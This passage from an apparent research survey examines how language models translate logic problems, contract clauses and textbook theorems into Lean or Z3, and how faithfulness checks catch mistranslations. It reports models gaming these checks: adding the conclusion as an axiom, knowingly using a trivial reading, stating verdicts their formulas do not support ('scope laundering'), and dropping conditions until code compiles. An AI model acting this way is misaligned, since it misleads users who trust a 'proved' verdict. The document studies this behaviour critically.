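One FOLIO problem shows how differently the two models failed. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The question is whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the label is "true". A reader connects the two by knowing that a country that wins the most medals in the host city wins the most at the games held there.

GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place, WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo). It translated the question as a claim about an event, WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics). Lean can't get from one to the other without an explicit rule:

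If event e took place in location l, and country c won the most medals in l, then c won the most medals at e.

GPT-5 could have added this rule, which is true and easy to defend, but in the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom instead. The proof compiled, but GPT-5 acknowledged that the extra axiom was not legitimate and reported "uncertain", which counted as wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 translated both the premise and the question as wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic), so the proof was a single step from an axiom to an identical theorem. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway and answered "true". The answer counted as correct, and the model judge missed the problem.

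Kim and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1's version as unfaithful, although many readers would take "in Tokyo" to mean "at the Tokyo games". The objection is that the proof no longer depends on where the games took place. If another premise had put the last games in Paris, the same axiom would still prove the conclusion, even though the text would no longer support it.

Case 41 is a clearer mistranslation. The question concerns "a design by Max", but DeepSeek-R1 used a predicate meaning that Max adores the design. The judge missed this too. Kim and colleagues warn that correct answers may also come from unfaithful translations that none of their signals would detect.

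### Enforcing the lock

Software can enforce what Kim and colleagues only requested. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a formal statement about a program before another tries to prove it. The system freezes the statement, and a checker rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or uses an axiom outside an approved list.

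An approved list of axioms suits mathematics, where most proofs need only a few standard ones. For example, the main theorem in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) depends on three. But in the logic problems every premise was an axiom, so an approved list would have to include the model's own translation of the premises.

Another option is to write the premises as hypotheses inside the theorem, giving it the form "if h1 and h2, then the goal". Freezing the theorem then freezes the premises too, and any axiom added later shows up in an audit. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) uses a similar rule in a prompt, which requires the model to state as an explicit hypothesis any premise it has not established.

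These measures would have blocked the axioms GPT-5 added in the second stage, but not DeepSeek-R1's version of the medal premise, which was already in place when the first stage ended. In the mathematics project, people still had to read the main theorem and its definitions to confirm they matched the published result.

### Contracts and the assumptions they leave out

Case 177 depended on an assumption that most readers would make without noticing. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found that contracts rely on many such assumptions when they tested solvers on real legal text in *Know Your Limits*. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied the choice of formal language.) They used ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract (the premise) with a statement it may support (the hypothesis).

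The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues replaced them with the strictly logical labels "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral", which correspond to FOLIO's "true", "false" and "unknown".

The main effect was to move 71 examples from "entailed" to "neutral". In one of them, the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. If x stands for a purpose, a simple translation is:

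- Premise: ∀x (Use(x) → DisclosedFor(x))
- Hypothesis: ∀x (Use(x) → StatedInAgreement(x))

To derive the hypothesis from the premise, a solver needs ∀x (DisclosedFor(x) → StatedInAgreement(x)), meaning that the agreement states every purpose of disclosure. The premise alone does not guarantee the hypothesis, because the parties could have settled the purpose over the phone, although a lawyer might assume they had not. Under the strict definition, "neutral" is therefore the right answer, even with a faithful translation.

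The paper gives inconsistent sample sizes. According to the text, Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples, but the label totals in their table add up to 500 (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral). They then added modified hypotheses that supplied the missing assumptions, for a total of 610 examples. A starting figure of 500 fits better, because 295 neutral examples out of 610 would give the 48% neutral share that the paper reports. If the totals describe the labels after relabelling, 210 examples were originally entailed and about a third of them became neutral. The experiments may have used fewer than 610 examples, since some of the error rates are 0.18%, or about one in 550.

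### Verdicts that no solver returned

Wang and colleagues tested five models on these examples in three conditions. In direct classification, the model read the English and chose a label. In the second, it translated the text into formulas and then gave the verdict itself, as if it had run a solver. In the third, Z3 ran on the translation. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of its Z3 code that was still invalid after up to three rounds of repair.

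| Model | Direct classification | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 | Invalid Z3 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%. The low Z3 scores of the last three models are partly due to invalid code, which counts as a wrong answer.

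Claude's score with Z3 is uncertain. The paper reports an accuracy of 74.5%, but its breakdown of wrong answers by type adds up to only 12%, which would mean an accuracy of 88%. In that case Claude would have done better with Z3 than by reasoning over the formulas itself. The text also describes the 25.5% error rate as the share of cases with faulty code, not wrong answers.

When the model gave the verdict itself, it generated text without running any code. For the clause about purposes, a model can write both formulas, leave out the assumption that connects them, and still report "entailed" because most people would read the English that way. Z3 returns "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% with invalid code excluded.

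Such a verdict can match the label, since the model may interpret the contract more accurately than its formulas represent it. The formulas are then no evidence for the answer, although a user who sees them next to it would probably assume they are. The opposite error was rarer. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, depending on the model, Z3 correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed in its own formulas.

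### Which assumptions to allow

Wang and colleagues gave their annotators and their models conflicting instructions. They told the annotators to rely on the premise alone, without legal knowledge or common business practice. In the translation prompt, they told the models to write out the assumptions that apply in the context of a contract. A model that followed this instruction could add a sensible assumption, prove the hypothesis and be marked wrong because the label was "neutral".

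Some additions went well beyond the text. One translation of a clause that required either party to return materials on request included axioms about permissions and about obligations that continue after the agreement ends.

The annotators also had trouble distinguishing "entailed" from "neutral". Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between these two. The guidelines rely on an unstated assumption that whatever is required is also permitted. They classify "the company may disclose information to affiliates" as entailed by "the company must disclose information to affiliates". In first-order logic, "must" and "may" would usually be separate predicates, so a solver would need this assumption as an extra rule.

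Unstated assumptions matter less in FOLIO, whose annotators tried to write the necessary common knowledge into the text. Brunello and colleagues found that Z3's result on the original formulas differed from the label in 18% of cases, and they attribute only about 2% to missing background knowledge. In the contract study, the 71 relabelled examples make up 14% of the 500.

For contracts, Wang and colleagues suggest that when Z3 returns "neutral", a program could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and ask a lawyer whether to accept them. They have not yet tested this.

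## Audits of formal statements that compile in Lean

In mathematics, a model rarely has to write its own axioms, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines sets, functions, groups and most other standard objects. The model still has to translate the theorem statement.

### Three versions of one theorem

A standard result in analysis is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of this theorem, shown here with `sorry` in place of the proofs:

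```
theorem A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry

theorem B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry

theorem C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
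```

Version A is faithful. It means that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as it is anywhere else in K.

Version B leaves out the condition that K is non-empty. The empty set is compact, and every function on it is continuous, but it contains no point x, so Version B is false.

Version C swaps the two quantifiers. It means that for each point y there is some point x, which may depend on y, where f is at least as large as it is at y. Choosing x = y always works, so version C is true of any function on any set, whether or not the function has a maximum.

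Lean accepts all three as well formed because, at this stage, it checks only that every name refers to something, that each function receives the kind of input it expects, and that the whole expression is a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false. False propositions also pass these checks, as they must if people are to use Lean to refute them.

Asking for a proof would help with version B, which has none, but not with version C, which has a very short one.

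The English sentence doesn't mention non-emptiness either. Version B translates it word for word, and version A adds a condition that mathematicians take for granted. As with contracts, someone has to decide which unstated assumptions a translation may include.

### Statements from four textbooks

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a statement that compiles is also faithful. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied unaided reasoning.) They collected 227 statements from four free university textbooks: 97 on algebra, 63 on topology, 48 on real analysis and 19 on complex analysis.

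The books contain no Lean code, and a statement can have several correct translations, so the study had no reference translations. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each compiled translation with the English and graded it from 0 to 10. The study accepted a translation if both models gave it at least 9.

Seven of the eight systems had one attempt at each statement. Zhang and colleagues built the eighth, an agent in which GPT-5.2 could call tools repeatedly. The agent could request a draft from Herald (a smaller model specialized in formalization), look up names in Mathlib or on the web, and compile its code to see Lean's error messages.

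| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap in points | Gap due to translation errors | Rejected share of compiled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 17% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 | 32% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 | 63% |
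| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 53% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 | 70% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 58% |

For the agent, people decided which rejections were translation errors. For the other systems, two newer models did.

The gap in points can mislead, because a system whose statements rarely compile can't have a large gap. Kimina-Prover's gap was only 6.5 points, compared with the agent's 29.5, but the judges rejected more than half of the few Kimina-Prover statements that compiled. Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover were both trained to prove theorems, and they often wrote proofs or malformed code when the prompt asked only for a statement. Many errors by the one-shot systems were obvious, such as translations that were tautologies or had conditions that nothing could satisfy.

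### What the human reviewers found

One expert reviewed a random sample of the agent's translations and confirmed that 67 of the 70 accepted by both judges were faithful. Three blinded reviewers then examined all 67 translations that had compiled but did not pass the judges. By majority vote, they found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. Combining the two audits, Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the agent's compiled statements were unfaithful.

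The same three reviewers also assessed Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, on a random sample of the statements. Their majority verdict matched the judges' verdict on 54 of 59.

The human labels have some weaknesses. Two of the three reviewers are authors of the paper, and the reviewers differed in strictness. One passed 22 of the agent's 67 rejected translations, while another scored 62 of them and passed 8. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the audits, including one that omitted the condition a ≤ b and was false without it.

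Two of the agent's errors compiled and were hard to see. In one, the exercise is to prove that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's version looks like a literal translation. But some matrices have no inverse, and Mathlib defines A⁻¹ as the zero matrix in those cases so that the notation always has a value. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. A reader who doesn't know Mathlib's convention can't find this error from the formula alone. The two judges gave the translation 6 and 10, and the reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

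The other example concerns logarithms of complex functions. A function g has a logarithm on a region exactly when g is never zero there and turns every loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the agent's version, the second condition only requires that some shrinkable loop exists at the right point. A loop that stays at that point always qualifies, much as x = y always works in version C of the maximum theorem, so the condition rules nothing out and the statement is false. For example, g(z) = z is never zero on the plane with zero removed, but it has no logarithm there.

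### What compiler feedback adds

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with every combination of Herald drafts, search, and compiler feedback to find out which tools produced its gap. This table omits the combinations with drafts because drafts made no measurable difference to the number accepted.

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 |
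| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Search and compiler feedback | 189 | 132 | 57 |

Averaged over all combinations, feedback raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points. The judges accepted translations accounting for 27.2 points of that gain and rejected the other 22.1 points, nearly half, as unfaithful. Some of those rejections were mistakes. If people would confirm about four in five rejections, as they did for the full agent, unfaithful translations would account for a little over a third of the gain.

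Feedback was still the most useful tool, and on its own it nearly tripled the number of accepted translations. But it also made compiling weaker evidence that a translation was correct. Without tools, 83% of the statements that compiled were accepted, compared with 63% with feedback alone.

The agent's design partly explains this. A run ended as soon as Lean accepted the code. The prompt also asked the model to check the meaning, but the software did not enforce this. As with the repair loop in Logic-LM, a model can get rid of an error message without preserving the meaning, for instance by dropping an awkward condition or substituting a simpler concept.

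When the agent had compiler feedback, the judges rejected 76 translations that compiled without search and 57 with it, possibly because search let the model look up what a Mathlib name meant before using it. Without feedback, search raised the number from 9 to 29, but many more translations also compiled. With feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take longer, however, and the longest runs include those that reached the 24-step limit, so repeated repair may not explain the lower acceptance rate.

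### Results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to two much newer models. Each model had one attempt and no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not available, so GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the results in the table, including those for its own translations.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 23.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
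| Accepted by GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Compiled but rejected | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| Rejections classed as translation errors | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Both new models wrote more statements that compiled than the GPT-5.2 agent did with all its tools. Neither used a repair loop, which could have changed the meaning of its translations.

The rejections also had different causes. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, reviewed each rejected translation, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the review. They classed 4 of the two new models' 54 rejections as translation errors and 32 as mistakes by the judge. They attributed 11 to defects in the textbook statements and the remaining 7 to a mistake by the judge, a textbook defect or both.

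In one case, the textbook claims that two continuous functions from a space X to a space Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset of X. The claim requires Y to be Hausdorff, but the book mistakenly puts this condition on X. Both models copied the error and wrote essentially the same Lean statement. GPT-5.2 gave one statement a score of 10 and the other a score of 4.

The strongest evidence that the judge is inconsistent comes from Lean proofs rather than from reviewers. GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

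If a judge's error rates stay fixed, most of its rejections will be false alarms once the translator is good enough. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and catches 90% of unfaithful ones. If 30 out of 100 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 27 of those and 7 faithful ones, so most rejections are real errors. If only 1 in 100 is unfaithful, it still rejects about 10 faithful translations and at most one unfaithful one. The measured gap is therefore much less informative about the new models than about the old ones.

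This is good evidence that translation of textbook statements has improved a lot, but it doesn't give an error rate. The review covered only rejected translations, and nobody has checked the 378 that GPT-5.2 accepted. In the earlier audits, people disagreed with about 4% of the judges' acceptances. If the same rate held here, and if the review classified the rejections correctly, about nine in ten of each new model's 227 translations would be faithful.

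The reviewers were not independent either. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations, and GPT-6.1 Sol comes from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-6 Astra. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same review procedure on rejections that people had labelled, it found 47 of 57 errors, missing about one in six. Correcting for that miss rate would raise the expected number of errors from 4 to about 5. Counting everything that either reviewer flagged would raise it to 8.

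The textbooks are also public, so the new models may have been trained on the statements. None of the statements come from current research.

Whether correcting a false textbook statement counts as a translation error matters more for these models than for weaker ones. Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing condition to three textbook statements that are false as written. For two of them, the condition was that the spaces be non-empty, which is also the difference between versions A and B of the maximum theorem. GPT-5.2 rejected these repairs and gave a score of 10 to GPT-6 Astra's literal translations. The review counted neither approach as an error. Counting the repairs would have raised Claude's total from 3 to 6.

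### When a false statement becomes provable

A repair like Claude's is useful to someone who wants a correct theorem, but it defeats the purpose of using Lean to find out whether a claim is true. Several research groups use Lean this way, translating each step of a model's reasoning and checking whether it holds.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested translation systems for this use. They looked for two faults. In error induction, a true step becomes a false formal statement. In silent correction, a false step becomes a true one. The test works as follows:

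1. Start with 12,784 individual steps from 1,179 solutions to mathematics problems, all of which human experts had marked as free of errors.
2. Have GPT-5.2 alter each step slightly so that it becomes false.
3. Have each system translate both versions into Lean.
4. Have an automated prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, try to prove each translation and also its negation.

If the prover proves the translation of a false step or refutes the translation of a true one, the translation must be wrong. Nobody has to read the Lean code or supply a reference translation. But the method relies on the altered steps being false, and three model judges rated about 98% of them false. Human annotators checked a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement on 96%.

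Cornish and colleagues combine the results into one score:

U = ½ × E + ½ × S + F

E is the share of true steps that the prover refuted after translation, S is the share of false steps that it proved, and F is the share of all steps for which the system produced no usable Lean. E and S are halved because true and false steps each make up half of the test. U is a lower bound on the share of failures, since the prover can miss a proof but cannot accept an invalid one.

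The eight systems were four small models specialized in formalization, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and four large general-purpose models.

| System | Kind | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | Specialized | Best overall score of the four specialized models and least error induction, but the most silent correction on the three harder problem sets |
| StepFun-Formalizer | Specialized | Second-best overall score of the four |
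| Kimina-Autoformalizer | Specialized | Clearly behind StepFun overall |
| Herald | Specialized | Often produced no usable Lean |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | Most true steps proved; better overall than Goedel on every problem set |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | Most false steps refuted; better overall than Goedel on every problem set |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus | General | Less silent correction than the specialized models |

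Goedel, the specialized model that handled true steps best, was also the one most likely to make false steps provable. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. When they repeated the test with errors made by simple text-editing rules, such as changing a number, the share of false steps that Goedel made provable rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problem sets.

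The comparison between specialized and general models is less controlled. The general models received a prompt that told them not to correct mathematical mistakes and showed examples of false statements translated literally. The paper describes no such instruction for the specialized models, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. The general models are also much larger.

"Silent correction" covers several different faults, as these examples show.

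| False step | System | What the translation did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun-Formalizer | Replaced 118 with the correct product, 108 |
| The length is 12 units (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | Dropped the geometry and stated that 12 = 12 |
| Given 3ˣ = 5, 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45) | Kimina-Autoformalizer | Made x a whole number, so the condition is impossible and anything follows from it |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | Made n a whole number, so Lean rounded both fractions down to 0 |

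Only StepFun corrected the mistake. The other three translations are provable because they lost or distorted the content. A user who saw only the verdict "proved" would be misled in every case.

Another example from Claude Opus 4.7 is more debatable. In the original step, change equals the amount paid minus the total cost, and the altered version replaces the minus sign with a plus. Claude used the altered equation as both a hypothesis and the conclusion, which makes the theorem worthless as a check. But the step doesn't otherwise define the three quantities, so even the correct equation is unprovable unless the translation assumes it or adds a definition of change. Cornish and colleagues tried to exclude steps that only define something, but they seem to have missed this one.

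Error induction usually came from a missing condition. In one problem, a, b and c are the roots of a particular cubic equation. Herald's translation kept only the condition that their product is 1, with the conclusion that their cubes sum to 3. The prover refuted this with the values 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes sum to −1.

A system can score well on this test without being faithful. Version C of the maximum theorem would pass, for instance, because the English sentence and the Lean statement are both true. Cornish and colleagues recommend using the benchmark alongside other measures.

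### Students' mistakes in a linear algebra course

The false steps in FaithformBench are artificial, but *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) found silent correction in real student work. The tool lets students write proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Language models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it, and another model translates the result back into English. The researchers used the tool in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course and observed 23 students using it.

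People who knew the course material compared the students' steps with the Lean translations. They judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (just under 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). Testing the system only on correct mathematics would therefore have understated its error rate on incorrect steps by a factor of about ten, and those are the steps a student most needs it to catch.

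In 12 of the 22 unfaithful translations of incorrect steps, the compiler loop had repaired the student's mistake, despite an instruction in the prompt to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such a product as badly formed, so the system would keep rewriting the statement until it compiled.

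An instruction like that can't work for this kind of mistake. In Lean's usual notation, a product of mismatched matrices has no meaning, so no direct translation of the student's step will compile. The system would have to treat the compile error as its answer and tell the student that the sizes don't match, which it can't do if its loop accepts only statements that compile.

Students' vague writing was the other main cause of unfaithful translations. When a step was ambiguous or trivial, the system sometimes translated it into a stronger claim than the student had made.

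LeanSide shows students an English version of what it has formalized, so they can notice such changes. The model that writes this version is given only the Lean code and any error message, so it can't copy the student's words. Students' judgements matched the experts' on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. But the researchers asked them about each step, and students working alone may look less carefully.

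Faithful translations rarely led to a wrong verdict. The system marked 40 of 1,020 correct steps as wrong, mostly because its prover failed or the student hadn't stated the type or size of a variable. It marked one incorrect step as right because it had classified the step as a repetition of a known fact, and it did not send such steps to Lean.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Benchmarks for automated provers usually supply the formal statement, so a prover's score depends on whether that statement matches the problem. The widely used benchmark miniF2F contains olympiad-level problems in English and in formal languages. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) documents mismatches between the benchmark's English and Lean versions.

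Some of the English versions give a wrong answer or one inconsistent with the original problem. Others give no answer, while the Lean version has the answer built in. For example, if the English problem is to find the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7 and the formal statement is that the remainder is 2, the formal task only requires checking the answer, not finding it. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar mismatch when the formal statement leaves out the options.

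The paper offers two corrected versions of miniF2F. In the simpler one, miniF2F-v2s, the English states the answer and omits the multiple-choice options, so it matches the Lean statement. In the other, miniF2F-v2c, the Lean statement includes the options or leaves a gap for the answer, so the system has to find the answer as well as prove it.

Zhang and colleagues found faults in the textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation* too, flagging 18 of the 227. Nine are false as written in the books, seven lost necessary context when the researchers extracted them, and two use an undefined term. One of the false statements refers to "any proper normal subgroup" but needs to exclude the trivial subgroup, another case that authors often overlook.

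These faults affect strong systems more than weak ones. Excluding the 18 defective statements reduces the gap between compiled and accepted translations from 29.5 to 27.8 points for the GPT-5.2 agent and from 11.0 to 7.2 points for GPT-6 Astra. About a third of GPT-6 Astra's gap therefore came from statements that were already defective before any model translated them.

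## How well faithfulness checks work

Reference formulas and benchmark statements can themselves be wrong, so several research groups have built programs that test directly whether a translation is faithful. Such a check can miss an unfaithful translation or raise a false alarm by rejecting a faithful one. Neither error rate means much alone, because a check can avoid all false alarms by accepting every translation, or all misses by rejecting every translation.

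### Equivalence with a reference formula

A solver can check a candidate formula F against a reference formula R by testing whether ¬(F ↔ R) is unsatisfiable. In first-order logic, this check accepts an unfaithful formula only if the reference is wrong. Its weakness is that it can reject a faithful formula whose predicates differ from the reference's. Brunello and colleagues avoid this by giving the model the reference formula's predicates, with their meanings, before it translates. The resulting scores therefore don't measure how well a model chooses its own vocabulary, and that choice is where symbol drift arises.

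The naming problem is worse in Lean. In *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had two systems translate 143 theorems from theoretical computer science and scored the translations with BEq+, a test that looks for Lean proofs in both directions between a translation and its reference. Only 8 translations from one system passed, and 5 from the other. The benchmark's creators reported a best score of 11.2%, from Claude Opus 5 with eight tries per theorem. Much of the failure seems to come from the test itself. In 91 of the 143 theorems, the reference declares a new type. If the translation declares the same type separately, Lean treats the two as different, and BEq+ doesn't match them up. All 5 of the weaker system's passing translations were among the other 52 theorems.

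Equivalence can also be too easy to prove in Lean. If Mathlib is enough to prove both F and R, it is enough to prove F ↔ R, whatever the two statements mean. For example, a strong prover can derive the real maximum theorem (version A in the previous section) from the trivial version C by ignoring C and proving A directly. An equivalence test therefore has to restrict the prover to short, simple arguments, which causes more false alarms.

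### Sentences with more than one reading

A single reference also assumes that each sentence has one meaning. "Every student read a book" has two legitimate translations:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))
- ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

The upper formula lets each student read a different book, while the lower one requires a single book that they all read. If Ana read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false. If a dataset stores one of these formulas as its reference, the other will be marked wrong.

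*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) states that up to 48% of the sentences in audited datasets have more than one legitimate reading, citing the audit by Brunello and colleagues discussed earlier. That figure is the highest of three very different rates. It comes from MALLS, a dataset whose sentences GPT-4 wrote, where reviewers judged 48 of the first 100 test sentences ambiguous. The rate was 16.4% for FOLIO and 8.4% for GGC, a set of logic exercises. (The audit's abstract gives slightly higher rates, 51% for MALLS and 17.8% for FOLIO.) Brunello and colleagues also note that there is no standard test for ambiguity and that other reviewers could reasonably judge some sentences differently.

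Even the lower rates of ambiguity affect scores. Suppose a share *a* of sentences have two equally natural readings and the reference records one of them at random. A translator that always produces a legitimate reading will match the reference on 1 − a/2 of sentences. A flawless translator would therefore score 76% if *a* is 48%, and 92% if *a* is 16%. The real loss is probably smaller, because people usually prefer one reading and annotators tend to record it. But a difference of a few points between two good systems may only reflect how often each one picks the same reading as the annotators.

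### FOL-Proof: deriving the readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz replace the single reference with every reading that a grammar allows. SEDAC used a grammar too, but one written for PrOntoQA's sentences. FOL-Proof starts from the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-built grammar of general English, and works as follows:

1. A parser checks that the candidate formula is well formed.
2. The grammar analyses the English sentence. It may return several analyses. In "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", for instance, either the students or the teacher may have the telescope.
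3. Each analysis leaves the order of the quantifiers open, and another program lists the possible orders. "Every student read a book" has two.
4. Fixed rules turn each ordered analysis into a first-order formula. If a construction has no rule, the system skips that analysis.
5. The system matches the candidate's predicate names to the words of the sentence. It allows for capital letters and inflection ("saw" and "see") but not for synonyms.
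6. Z3 tests whether the candidate is equivalent to each derived formula.
7. The system certifies the candidate if it matches any derived formula. It rejects the candidate if the search was complete and Z3 found a difference every time. Otherwise, it abstains.

The system would accept a formula that matches either reading of "Every student read a book." It would reject a formula meaning that every student read every book, because that matches neither reading. It makes these decisions without using a language model.

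Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on translations by three small models from 2024. Its verdicts agreed with the reference formulas in 99.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the test set. Agreement was 100% on ProofWriter, where this test covered only sentences that the system's rules could handle. When run on all 8,049 of ProofWriter's own correct formulas, FOL-Proof abstained on 22.2%.

Abstentions add up when a question depends on many sentences. Clark and Katz also had FOL-Proof guard a reasoning program, which answered a question only if every premise and the question itself had a certified translation. The table compares this with using the first translation that ran. (RuleTaker is another set of templated rules and facts, similar to ProofWriter.)

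| Test set | Answered with certificates | Correct among those | Answered without checking | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% | 96.5% | 88.4% |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% | 51.9% | 98.6% |

The unanswered questions are not all due to the grammar's limits, since the small models often wrote formulas that deserved rejection.

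FOL-Proof disagreed with the references on 52 translations in PrOntoQA and LongFaithCheck, a test set that Clark and Katz built, each time by certifying a formula that the reference contradicts. Five involved sentences like "Some girl saw every boy", which is ambiguous. Another five had the form "Some students are not members", and FOL-Proof certified a formula meaning that no student is a member. The other 42 had the form "Cats are not dogs", for which it certified "Not every cat is a dog". Clark and Katz note that counting all 52 as ambiguity would raise accuracy to 100%, but they acknowledge that speakers don't normally intend the last two kinds of reading. For a user, those 47 are translation errors that the check missed. From "no student is a member", for example, a solver would prove that a student named Ana is not a member, which the text doesn't support.

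All four test sets use simple, artificial English. LongFaithCheck has longer sentences, with 7 to 10 predicates each, but a program generated those too. Clark and Katz also used a language model to help adapt the rules in step 4 to each test set's conventions, and tested them on cases from the benchmarks. The rules don't cover most relative clauses, pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, or words such as "must" and "may", so the system would probably abstain on much of a contract.

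Because FOL-Proof checks one sentence at a time, it also can't detect symbol drift or a problem that relies on a fact missing from the text.

FOL-Proof's diagnoses can help a model repair rejected translations. Clark and Katz gave a model three attempts to fix each of 500 rejected translations from LongFaithCheck. It fixed 4.8% when told only that the formula had failed, and 22.8% when given FOL-Proof's diagnosis of the error. The rate rose to 62.6% when the prompt also included the readings closest to the wrong formula, written as complete formulas. The model could copy the answer from these, so this last result is weak evidence that it could work out the correction itself. If a sentence is ambiguous, the closest reading may also not be the one the writer meant.

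### Translation back into English

When there is no reference or grammar to check against, a system can have a model describe the formula in English and compare the description with the source. This assumes that the model describes the formula as written and that the comparison catches any difference in meaning.

Translating a formula back into English can miss an error if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. For example, a model might confuse "only members vote" with "all members vote". It would translate the first sentence as ∀x (Member(x) → Vote(x)), then describe that formula as "only members vote". The description matches the source exactly, so the check misses the error. Hiding the source from the model that writes the description, as LeanSide does, wouldn't help if that model shares the confusion.

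Another version translates the formula into English and back into a formula, then uses a solver to compare the two formulas. The comparison is exact, but it doesn't include the source sentence. If the model accurately describes the reversed rule as "all members vote" and translates that correctly, the two formulas match and the original mistranslation passes the check.

Clark and Katz tested these checks on thousands of correct formulas and on altered versions of them, each with one change, such as a reversed implication or a removed negation. The table shows the share of altered formulas that each check missed and its false alarms on the correct formulas. "Majority" is the majority verdict of three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

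| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English to formula, majority | 69% / 10% | 84% / 6% | 1% / 99% |
| Back-translation, compared clause by clause, majority | 17% / 33% | 17% / 2% | 21% / 54% |
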